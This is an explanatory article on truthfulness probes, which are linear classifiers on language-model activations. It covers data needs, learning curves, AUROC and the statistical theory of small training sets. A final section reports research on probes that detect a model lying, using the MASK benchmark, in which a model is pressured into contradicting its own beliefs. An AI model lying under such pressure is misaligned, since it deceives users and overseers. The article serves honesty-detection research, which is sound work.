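# How much labelled data a truthfulness probe needs, and whether statements written by a language model can replace curated ones

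## What a truthfulness probe is and how its need for data is measured

A large language model predicts how a text will continue. As it processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and researchers have found that these tend to differ between true and false sentences. A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses this difference. It takes the activations a sentence produces inside a language model (the target model) and returns a score for whether the sentence is true. Researchers train the probe on statements labelled true or false, without changing the target model.

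Language models sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose even though their activations seem to contain the information needed to catch the error. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on activations and tested it on topics absent from its training data. It labelled 71% to 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the target model. When they gave one of the two models a few worked examples and asked it whether statements were true, its answers were barely better than guessing. Running a probe takes almost no computation, but labelling its training data takes work because somebody has to establish whether each statement is true. It therefore matters how many labels a probe needs and whether statements written by a language model can replace curated ones.

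### From a sentence to a score

Two example statements are "The city of Paris is in France." and its false counterpart, "The city of Paris is in Japan." The target model splits each sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them from the output of the layer below. Llama-2-7B, one of the models Azaria and Mitchell used, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. An eight-token sentence like the one about France therefore produces just over a million activations.

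Most truthfulness probes use only one of these vectors, the one at the last token in one chosen layer. In models of this type, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this choice. They had a model judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then copied in activations from a second run in which the city was Toronto, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the verdict moved towards "true". Copying had a strong effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt, where the verdict forms. They chose the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. Activations from the last word were less reliable because statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered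 together whether they were true or not.

Researchers choose the layer by experiment. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compute for every layer how far true statements lie from false ones relative to the scatter within each class, and use the layer with the highest ratio. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question the habit of probing the last token. They point out that a sentence about Paris acquires a truth value at the word "France", and that the model is not guaranteed to carry the signal on to the full stop. Their own probe examines every token.

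Call the chosen vector $x$. A linear probe multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}x + b)$$

The weights $\theta$ define a direction in activation space, and $b$ shifts the cut-off. Many researchers first subtract the average activation from every $x$ and drop $b$, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) does this too.

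A logistic regression probe gets its weights by minimising a loss over the $M$ training statements, where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

$$J = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\right]$$

The loss is large when the probe gives a confident but wrong score, and training lowers the loss by adjusting the probe's weights in small steps.

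A mass-mean probe skips the optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones:

$$\theta_{mm} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta_{mm}^{T}x)$$

Marks and Tegmark proposed the mass-mean probe because the direction found by logistic regression can tilt away from truth to avoid interference from another feature of the statements. When the test data are of the same kind as the training data, they add a correction, giving $\sigma(\theta_{mm}^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the two classes. The correction gives less weight to directions in which statements vary for reasons unrelated to truth. On the larger models they tried, mass-mean and logistic regression probes were about equally accurate.

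For example, suppose activations had only two entries, and the true training statements averaged (1, 0.5) and the false ones (−1, −0.5). The mass-mean direction would then be (2, 1). If the France sentence produces (0.8, 0.3), its weighted sum is 1.9 and its score is 0.87. If the Japan sentence produces (−0.6, 0.1), its weighted sum is −1.1 and its score is 0.25.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn against calling 0.87 a probability. The logistic function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, but this does not make it a calibrated probability. A score of 0.5 could mean either that the target model is uncertain or that the probe cannot classify the statement.

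### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test statements whose scores fall on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. It depends on the mix of true and false statements in the test set. If nine in ten are true, a probe that labels every statement true has an accuracy of 0.9. Researchers therefore usually make half the statements true and half false, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

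A probe's accuracy also depends on the cut-off, the score above which it counts a statement as true. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on 245 statements written by OPT-6.7b, one of their target models. The probe on the last layer reached an accuracy of only 0.62. It gave these looser sentences high scores, so the usual cut-off let too many false ones through. When the researchers used 30% of the statements to choose a new cut-off of about 0.87, the same probe's accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71.

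AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem because it needs no cut-off. It is the share of all possible pairs of one true and one false test statement in which the true one scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two true statements score 0.95 and 0.90 and two false ones score 0.80 and 0.70, a cut-off of 0.5 classes all four as true, so accuracy is 50%, but AUROC is 1.0. For the OPT statements, the last-layer probe had an accuracy of only 0.62 but an AUROC of 0.76. Shifts that move scores up or down together are common enough to matter. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that putting statements into a chat format shifted a truth probe's scores in this way but left its direction intact.

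A flexible probe could in principle reach a high AUROC even if the activations contained no information about truth. Bao and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and training four types of probe on the resulting activations. AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights.

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so improvements near the top are hard to see on a graph, even when more data is still helping. A step from 0.98 to 0.99 looks small but halves the share of wrongly ordered pairs. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, therefore plot the error, 1 − AUROC, on a logarithmic scale, and they caution that a measure with a ceiling can make steady improvement look like saturation.

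### Learning curves, plateaus and levels

To find out how many labels a probe needs, researchers plot a learning curve. They set aside a fixed test set, train probes on, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 labelled statements, and plot each probe's test score against the number of statements. With only ten statements, the score depends heavily on which ten are chosen, so careful researchers repeat the sampling several times at every size and report the average and spread. It also helps to nest the samples, so that the set of 20 contains the set of 10 plus ten more. The change in score between two sizes then shows the effect of the added statements, whereas with unrelated samples it would also reflect chance differences in which statements were drawn.

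Wu and Wei use ten training-set sizes, from 32 labels to a million, with three repeats and a test set of 36,000 examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) uses seven sizes, from 10 to 590, with eight draws at each. Its probes detect properties other than truth (high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow instructions), but its definitions also apply to truthfulness probes.

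A plateau is the part of the curve where more examples bring no measurable gain, and its level is the height of the curve there. Checkervarty chooses 0.01 AUROC as the threshold for a measurable gain, so his plateau starts at the smallest dataset size after which no further doubling adds more than that. The gains have a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, so he allows that the starting point may be off by one step in his list of sizes. For example, a plateau he places at 170 examples could instead begin at 110 or 350.

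Fitting a smooth curve to all the points makes less depend on any single one. Checkervarty uses

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC with $n$ examples, $L$ the starting value, $U$ the level and $k$ the steepness. The remaining constant, $m$, is the half-gain size, the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. It makes a poor shopping list. With $k = 1$, reaching 90% of the improvement takes nine times the half-gain size, and with $k = 0.5$ it takes 81 times. Nor does a small half-gain size mean a good probe, since one that climbs quickly from 0.50 to 0.60 and stays there has a small half-gain size too.

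A plateau is also specific to the training and test data used. Marks and Tegmark train probes on 80% of a dataset and test them on the remaining 20%, which measures performance on statements of the same kind. They also test on whole datasets of other kinds, which measures transfer. The two results can differ sharply. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on 70% of a set of statements about animals, and the probes scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the other 30%. But when they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the same facts with a "not" inserted, the probes did no better than chance on two of six topics. A learning curve could therefore be flat at 1.0 on held-out statements and at 0.5 on negated ones. More plain statements would not help in either case, though some statements containing "not" might well help with the negated ones.

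### What counts as one label

Checkervarty cites a finding by Junteng Liu and colleagues that truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. With 40 datasets, that makes 400 labels in total, not 10. Other studies count differently. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), for example, uses 1 to 10 positive examples, meaning members of the class the probe should detect, and doesn't include negative examples in that count.

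The number of distinct facts can be much lower than the number of labelled statements. For every city on their list, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement, then added a negated copy of each. Paris would contribute four labelled statements, all based on the single fact that it is in France. Wu and Wei build their truth data from pairs that differ only in the answer, so a million labels come from at most half a million pairs. The probe trains on statements, but the amount of checking depends on the number of facts, because a template can produce the other three Paris statements without further checking. A learning curve plotted against the number of statements may therefore overstate the checking such a dataset requires.

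A label records whether a statement is true in the world, which may differ from what the target model represents as true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad illustrate the difference with the false statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". If Bissau never appeared in the model's training text, the model's activations may contain nothing that corresponds to the label. If the model learned a mistake about the city, its activations may correspond to the opposite label. In both cases the label affects the probe much as a wrong label would, so collecting more statements about obscure cities may not improve the probe's accuracy.

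One remedy is to use only facts the model has almost certainly learned. Marks and Tegmark kept only cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries. Another is to test the target model beforehand and discard the statements it gets wrong. This makes the two meanings of "true" agree for the remaining statements, but leaves out the hard cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead add a third class, "neither", and train on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

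Even with well-matched labels, a probe may learn a property that correlates with truth instead of truth itself. Plausibility is the obvious candidate, because true statements about cities are usually also the more probable text. Negation can reverse this relationship. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated, which is decent evidence that Llama-2's activations contain truth-related information beyond plausibility. However, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

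The statements are either curated or written by a language model. A curated dataset is written from checked material, by hand or with templates. For most of their topics, Azaria and Mitchell used reference tables. They wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made it false by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). Templates still need care, so Marks and Tegmark chose the countries in their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might have been true more often than not, and a probe could have learned to recognize the word rather than truth.

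A generated dataset consists of true and false statements that a language model (the generator, which may be the target model itself) writes on request, with or without a check afterwards. It can cover subjects for which no tidy table exists. Curated and generated statements have been mixed from early on. For a sixth topic, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the output, and the researchers removed 48 facts that either of them had questioned.

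## What statistical theory predicts about small training sets

A linear probe for Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights, one per activation, and researchers often fit them to a few hundred labelled statements. With so many more weights than examples, the probe is certain to fit its training data but might still be useless on new statements. Its accuracy on those depends on how the activations are spread out.

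### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Draw three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line. There are eight ways to label them true or false, and in all eight a straight line can separate the true points from the false ones. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can handle at most 14 of them. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the count for any number of dimensions. If $N$ points lie in general position in $p$ dimensions (no $p$ of them are linearly dependent), a flat boundary through the origin can separate

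$$C(N,p) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of the $2^N$ possible labellings. When $N$ is no larger than $p$, the two numbers are equal, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. Adding the offset $b$ has the same effect as adding one dimension.

A probe with 4,096 activations as input can classify any 4,096 statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. By Cover's formula, the chance that a probe can perfectly separate randomly labelled statements is 98% for 8,000 statements, 50% for 8,192 and 1% for 8,400. A training accuracy of 100% on 500 statements is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about truth.

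Labels that do depend on the data are even easier to fit. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) calculates how many examples it takes to make a perfect fit impossible for Gaussian data. The number rises as the labels depend more strongly on the data. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of elliptical distributions. When a probe separates the training data perfectly, the logistic regression loss has no minimum. Doubling the probe's weights always lowers the loss, so training would enlarge them indefinitely. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights (regularisation) or stop training early.

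Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data would label it differently. With coin-toss labels in a high-dimensional space, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set has twice as many examples as the space has dimensions. At three times as many, about 12,300 statements for this probe, half of new points are still ambiguous. But truthfulness probes depend on two things that his calculation leaves out. Examples of one category may bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the bunches.

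### The expected accuracy of a mass-mean probe

Suppose the activations of true statements form a round Gaussian cloud centred on $\mu$, and those of false statements form an identical cloud centred on $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ dimensions. Suppose too that all the labels are correct and that the researcher already knows the midpoint between the clouds is zero.

The researcher trains a mass-mean probe on $n$ statements in total, half of them true. Half the difference between the two class means is

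$$w = \mu + \varepsilon,$$

where each entry of the error $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. (Halving the difference changes no classifications.) The score of a new true statement is $w^Tx$, which has mean $w^T\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma|w|$. The probe gets the statement right if the score is positive, and this happens with probability $\Phi(w^T\mu/\sigma|w|)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. By symmetry the probability is the same for false statements.

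On average $w^T\mu$ equals $|\mu|^2$, because the errors are as likely to help as to hurt. The squared length of $w$ behaves differently. Errors of either sign make it longer, so it averages $|\mu|^2 + p\sigma^2/n$. Putting these averages into the expression, and writing $d$ for $|\mu|/\sigma$, gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{d^2+p/n}}\right)$$

With unlimited data $p/n$ vanishes and accuracy reaches its ceiling, $\Phi(d)$. A ceiling of 95% corresponds to $d = 1.645$, for which the formula gives these accuracies:

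| Training statements | 10 noisy dimensions | 100 noisy dimensions | 4,096 noisy dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 78% | 55% |
| 100 | 95% | 92% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 95% | 94% |

In all three columns, the clouds are equally far apart relative to their spread along the truth direction. The columns differ in the number of other directions in which chance errors can accumulate. Training set size matters only through the ratio $p/n$, so 41 times as many noisy dimensions require 41 times as many statements. Coming within one point of the ceiling takes roughly three statements per dimension, or about 310 for 100 dimensions and 12,700 for 4,096.

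When $n$ is small, the gain over guessing grows with the square root of $n$. In the right-hand column, ten times the data raises the gain from 5 points to 16. In this model, AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}z)$, where $z$ is the quantity inside the brackets of the accuracy formula. An accuracy of 66% therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.72, and 95% to 0.99.

Knowing the midpoint in advance helps only a little. A researcher who estimates it from the same $n$ statements typically misplaces the cut-off by $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations of the score, which is about 0.3 for ten statements and 0.03 for a thousand. This error does not affect AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off.

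### Which dimensions count

Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance within each class along the cloud's $i$-th axis, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance along the truth direction, the line joining the two centres. The derivation then yields the same formula with $d = |\mu|/\sigma_t$ and with $p$ replaced by an effective number of noisy dimensions:

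$$p_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma_t^2}\right)^2$$

If all the variances are equal, the effective number of dimensions is $p$. But an axis with ten times the variance of the truth direction counts as 100 dimensions, and one with a tenth of the variance counts as 0.01. Suppose the variances of 4,096 axes fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the truth direction is the tenth axis. The effective number is then 164, and 100 statements give an accuracy of 90% under the same 95% ceiling. If the truth direction is the hundredth axis, the effective number is about 16,400, four times the number of activations, and 100 statements give only 58%.

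Which case applies depends on both the target model and the statements. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations along their directions of greatest variance, true and false statements from a single template separated clearly in the two larger Llama-2 models. In this favourable case, a few dozen labels should be enough to train a fairly accurate probe. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". This variation is large, and it is noise for a truthfulness probe.

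The best test of this kind of theory comes from image recognition. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object and gave it pictures of 1,000 new kinds. For each pair of new kinds, they averaged the activations for a few pictures of each and assigned every test picture to the nearer average, which amounts to a mass-mean probe with an estimated midpoint. One picture of each kind gave 92.0% accuracy and five gave 98.6%, although the layer had 2,048 activations. With an untrained copy of the network, five pictures of each kind gave only 56%.

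If these two averages came from one typical pair of kinds, the accuracy formula would give an effective number of dimensions of about 40. This estimate is rough because some pairs are much harder than others and the formula assumes a known midpoint, but it is far below 2,048.

Their own formula allows the two clouds to differ in size and shape. With $m$ examples of each concept, the error on concept $a$ is $1-\Phi(\text{SNR}_a)$, where the main terms are

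$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2 + (R_b^2/R_a^2-1)/m}{\sqrt{D_a^{-1}/m+\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\rVert^2/m+\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\rVert^2}}$$

Here $\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the centres relative to the spread of cloud $a$, and $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the clouds' sizes. The terms containing $U_a$ and $U_b$ measure how much of each cloud's variation lies along the line between the centres. With few examples, the size term raises the error on whichever class is more spread out. If false statements vary more than true ones, a probe trained on ten examples will make most of its mistakes on false statements. The final term in the square root is not divided by $m$, so it limits the probe's accuracy however many examples are added.

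The remaining quantity, $D_a$, is the participation ratio, which Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) define in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* as the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It counts the directions in which a cloud varies appreciably. For 4,096 directions, it is 4,096 if the variances are equal and 48 if they follow the 1, 1/2, 1/3 pattern.

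A larger $D_a$ lowers the error in this formula, whereas adding dimensions raises it in the table above, because the two calculations hold different things fixed. In the table, each added dimension brings its own variance, so total noise grows. Sorscher and colleagues measure distance relative to total spread, so adding dimensions divides a fixed total among more directions and leaves less noise in each. The participation ratio can matter a good deal in practice. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that differences in accuracy came from the participation ratio across most layers of deep image networks, but from the distance between centres in the human visual cortex.

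Language-model activations break the assumptions in other ways. A template filled with 20 countries may produce 20 small clumps instead of one smooth cloud. Statements about the same city have related errors, so $n$ of them contain less information than $n$ unrelated ones. The truth direction can also differ between kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that in a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for their negated versions. In the same model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement shared a direction.

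Multiplying $d^2$ in the formula's numerator by the cosine of the angle between the training and test directions accounts for this. If the directions are at right angles, the cosine is zero and accuracy stays at 50% however many training statements the researcher adds.

### Why pairs about one subject save labels

Much of the noise in a set of statements comes from their subjects. Activations for a sentence about Paris differ from those for a sentence about Lima in many ways unrelated to truth. If the true examples happen to include more European cities than the false ones, the difference between the two groups' mean activations will partly reflect whether a city is in Europe.

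Pairing removes this error. Write the activations of the two Paris statements, one true and one false, as

$$x^{+} = s + \mu + e^{+}, \qquad x^{-} = s - \mu + e^{-},$$

where $s$ is whatever the two sentences share because they are about Paris. Subtracting one from the other leaves $2\mu + e^{+} - e^{-}$, and $s$ has gone. A mass-mean probe needs no special step to benefit, because the difference between two class means equals the average of the differences within pairs. The researcher only has to make sure that both halves of every pair are in the training set.

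If subjects account for a share $r$ of the variance in every direction, pairing multiplies $p/n$ in the accuracy formula by $1-r$. With $r = 0.9$, 100 paired statements give the same accuracy as 1,000 unpaired ones. In the 4,096-dimension column, pairing therefore raises the accuracy from 100 statements from 66% to 85%. The maximum accuracy is still 95%, because each test statement is scored without a pair and its subject still shifts its score.

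Subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones preserves anything that differs between the two groups. Balancing the countries, as Marks and Tegmark did, averages out the differences between "France" and "Japan". But in a plain set of city statements, the true ones still pair city and country names that are associated with each other, so that difference remains after the subtraction.

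Negated copies help because they reverse this association. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposite statements to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets. When they added negated statements about cities, much of the improvement came on negated Spanish translations. But adding "smaller than" to "larger than" statements also helped on data with different wording, plausibly because it cancelled a misleading feature.

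### When logistic regression overtakes the mean difference

Pairing reduces the error in the estimated direction, but it cannot help if the mean difference would be the wrong direction even with unlimited data. Suppose a probe reads two activations, with class centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The mean difference weights the two activations equally and classifies 83% of cases correctly. The best linear probe divides each weight by that activation's variance, so it relies almost entirely on the less variable activation and classifies 98% correctly. Marks and Tegmark's covariance correction does this division, and they prove that with infinite data and equal covariances it gives the same direction as logistic regression.

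The covariance matrix of 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer statements than activations, the matrix estimated from them has no inverse. An unregularised probe trained on so few statements fits chance patterns in the sample that don't hold for the activations in general.

Changing the penalty in regularised logistic regression can move the probe gradually between the two solutions. When all weights are zero and the data are balanced and centred, the gradient of the logistic loss is $-\tfrac14(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$, so the first gradient-descent step is in the mass-mean direction. A heavy penalty keeps the probe close to that direction, while a lighter one lets it reduce the weights on activations that vary for reasons other than truth.

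Regularised logistic regression should therefore outperform averaging once there are enough statements to estimate the widest directions of noise, provided those directions overlap with the mean difference. Without that overlap, it has little advantage. It does not have to estimate all 8.4 million entries of the covariance matrix, and if a handful of directions cause most of the errors, some tens or hundreds of statements may be enough. Sorscher and colleagues report that with few examples, the usual alternatives did no better than averaging. The advantage may also disappear on other kinds of statement, where the noise is distributed differently.

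### Where a truth direction could come from

All of this assumes that true and false statements have different mean activations. Nobody trains a language model to label sentences as true, so the difference needs an explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that the difference arises because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the words that follow.

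They checked the premise on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event really happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread randomly across articles. The clustering is real but modest, and a news report that an event did not happen is quite different from a false claim.

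To see whether clustering is enough, they trained a one-layer model on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At around the same time, the model became less confident about the second attribute whenever the first was wrong.

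Analysis of a simplified model shows how a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones. The model retrieves the expected attribute and effectively subtracts the one in the statement. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. Normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the classes at that point.

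Some of this carries over to real language. Small transformers trained on pairs of factual sentences went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a factual one made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable than putting two true ones before it. Shifting one layer's activations by a multiple of the difference between the true and false means tended to make the correct answer more probable again.

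Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route, probably not the only one. If it is right, the target model must have memorised a fact before its activations can mark a statement about that fact as true or false, so $d$ would be close to zero for obscure facts. The theory gives less reason to expect one direction for every kind of statement, because they trained each model on only one type of fact and did not test transfer between types.

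### How many test statements a plateau requires

The curves in the table are smooth because they come from a formula. A measured accuracy $a$ on $N$ independent test statements has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

The standard error for an accuracy of 90% on 100 statements is 3 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 85% or 95%. In the column for 100 noisy dimensions, going from 100 to 1,000 training statements raises accuracy by 2.7 points. A test set of 100 would usually be too small to detect that rise, and a researcher might well report a plateau at 100 labels even though ten times the data removes a third of the errors.

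Testing both probes on the same statements gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their accuracy, since only statements on which they disagree affect it. If they disagree on 4% of statements, the difference has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 100 test statements and half a point with 1,600. Repeating the experiment with new training samples shows how much the choice of training statements matters, but it doesn't reduce the test-set error if every run uses the same test set.

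Measuring AUROC takes just as many statements. For an AUROC of 0.90 measured on 50 true and 50 false test statements, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.03, which is three times Checkervarty's plateau threshold of 0.01. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes about 4,000 test statements, so Wu and Wei's 36,000 are more than enough.

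## Learning curves when training and test data are of the same kind

Early research on truthfulness probes gives little indication of how many labels a probe needs. Wu and Wei list the factors that five earlier probe studies varied, and only one of the studies, from 2026, varied the number of labels. Marks and Tegmark did not, nor did Andy Zou and colleagues in *Representation Engineering* (2023). The more detailed learning curves come from 2025 and 2026, and they differ widely. Some probes barely improve after about a hundred examples, while others are still improving at a hundred thousand.

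### Curves for factual claims

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models know more facts than they state. They trained logistic regression probes to judge answers to questions about four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. They probed the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The test questions covered the same four relations but different facts. A probe's score was how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question, which amounts to AUROC calculated per question.

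The full training set had 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so 4,000 labelled answers. The probe's performance with 1,000 questions (2,000 labelled answers) was "very close" to its performance with the full set. Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison only to check that the probe had enough training data, and they give no figures for it. There was little to gain beyond 1,000 questions, but the curve may have flattened much earlier, even at 100, because they compared only two sizes.

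Their training data were also unusually clean. They used only questions that the target model had answered correctly, so it probably knew the facts. They sampled the incorrect answers from the same model, using a setting that makes its word choice more random. Invented wrong answers might have been so improbable that the probe learned to detect improbable text.

Wu and Wei's curves extend much further. They built their statements by inserting facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about people, places, organisations and works, into 37 templates such as "{h} was buried in {t}." They made false statements by substituting an answer that is true of a different subject. They sampled subjects across all levels of fame, so many are obscure. The source and style of the statements are the same in training and test, but no relation appears in both sets (who is married to whom, for example,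 appears only in the test set), so these curves partly measure transfer.

They trained two types of probe on 20 models from five families. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one token's activations at one layer. The streaming probe uses activations from every layer, scores every token and returns the highest score after smoothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the streaming probe has 100,352.

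For the streaming probe, one formula describes the error (1 − AUROC) of a model with $N$ billion parameters after training on $D$ labels:

$$E(N,D) = F + (0.5-F)\,\frac{D_0}{D+D_0}, \qquad F = A N^{-\alpha}, \qquad D_0 = \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The error starts at 0.5, the level of guessing, and falls towards a floor $F$ as labels are added. The half-gain size $D_0$ is the number of labels at which half of that fall has happened. In the Qwen2.5 family, $A$ is 0.147, $\alpha$ is 0.216 and $B$ is about 3,400. For the 7B model, which has 7.6 billion parameters, these values give a floor of 0.095 and a half-gain size of about 1,200. A probe on that model would have an AUROC of 0.70 with 1,200 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million.

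Probes on larger models need fewer labels to improve and reach a higher AUROC. When Wu and Wei fitted $D_0$ separately for each model, the half-gain size was 8,200 labels for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion). With a million labels, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the smallest model and 0.94 on the largest.

By Checkervarty's threshold, a curve reaches its plateau when doubling the labels adds less than 0.01 AUROC. In these fits, each doubling well past the half-gain size roughly halves the remaining gap to the floor. If that gap began at about 0.4, the plateau begins when the training set is almost 20 times the half-gain size, which is about 120,000 labels for the smallest model, 23,000 for the 7B model and 5,000 for the largest. These figures are rough because the formula with a shared $B$ differs from the Qwen2.5 measurements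 by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at worst.

More labels can still reduce the error after a plateau defined in this way. At 23,000 labels, the 7B model's error is about 0.115, and its floor is 0.095. Unlimited labels would therefore correct almost a fifth of the remaining wrongly ordered pairs, but each doubling of the labels would reduce the error only slightly.

A much smaller classifier can become useful with a handful of questions. *CHAIR* (2025) uses one with seven parameters to choose among candidate answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper trains it on 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 questions, with 50 random draws of each size. With very few questions, many draws improved the target model's accuracy, but a sizeable share made it much worse. That share shrank as the number of questions grew, and roughly 15 were enough to make an improvement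 likely. Each question has several labelled answers, so 15 questions supply more than 15 labels. The result is also weak evidence of where the curve levels off, because gains can become reliable while it is still rising.

### A few lies and many honest answers

A developer who wants to catch a model lying may have thousands of honest answers but only a few confirmed lies. Riya Tyagi and Stefan Heimersheim studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They say that earlier studies of small training sets, including Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) and Tillman and Mossing (2025), either reduced both classes equally or used at least 5% positive examples.

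Tyagi and Heimersheim's honesty experiment used MASK, a benchmark in which a model first answers neutral questions to establish what it believes. The model then answers under pressure to say something else. For instance, the prompt may add that the user's boss insists on a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower. They kept only the questions that Llama-3.3-70B had answered correctly at first, and trained probes on layer 50 to recognise dishonest replies. The label therefore records whether the model contradicts its own belief, a narrower property than whether a statement is true.

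They compared 13 types of probe, each over ten random shuffles of the data. For each number of positive examples (dishonest replies), they trained one probe with the same number of negatives and another with 340. The test set was always half positive and half negative. They also ran the experiment on spam emails with Gemma-2-9b and 1,750 negatives. The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe flags when it also wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

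| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |

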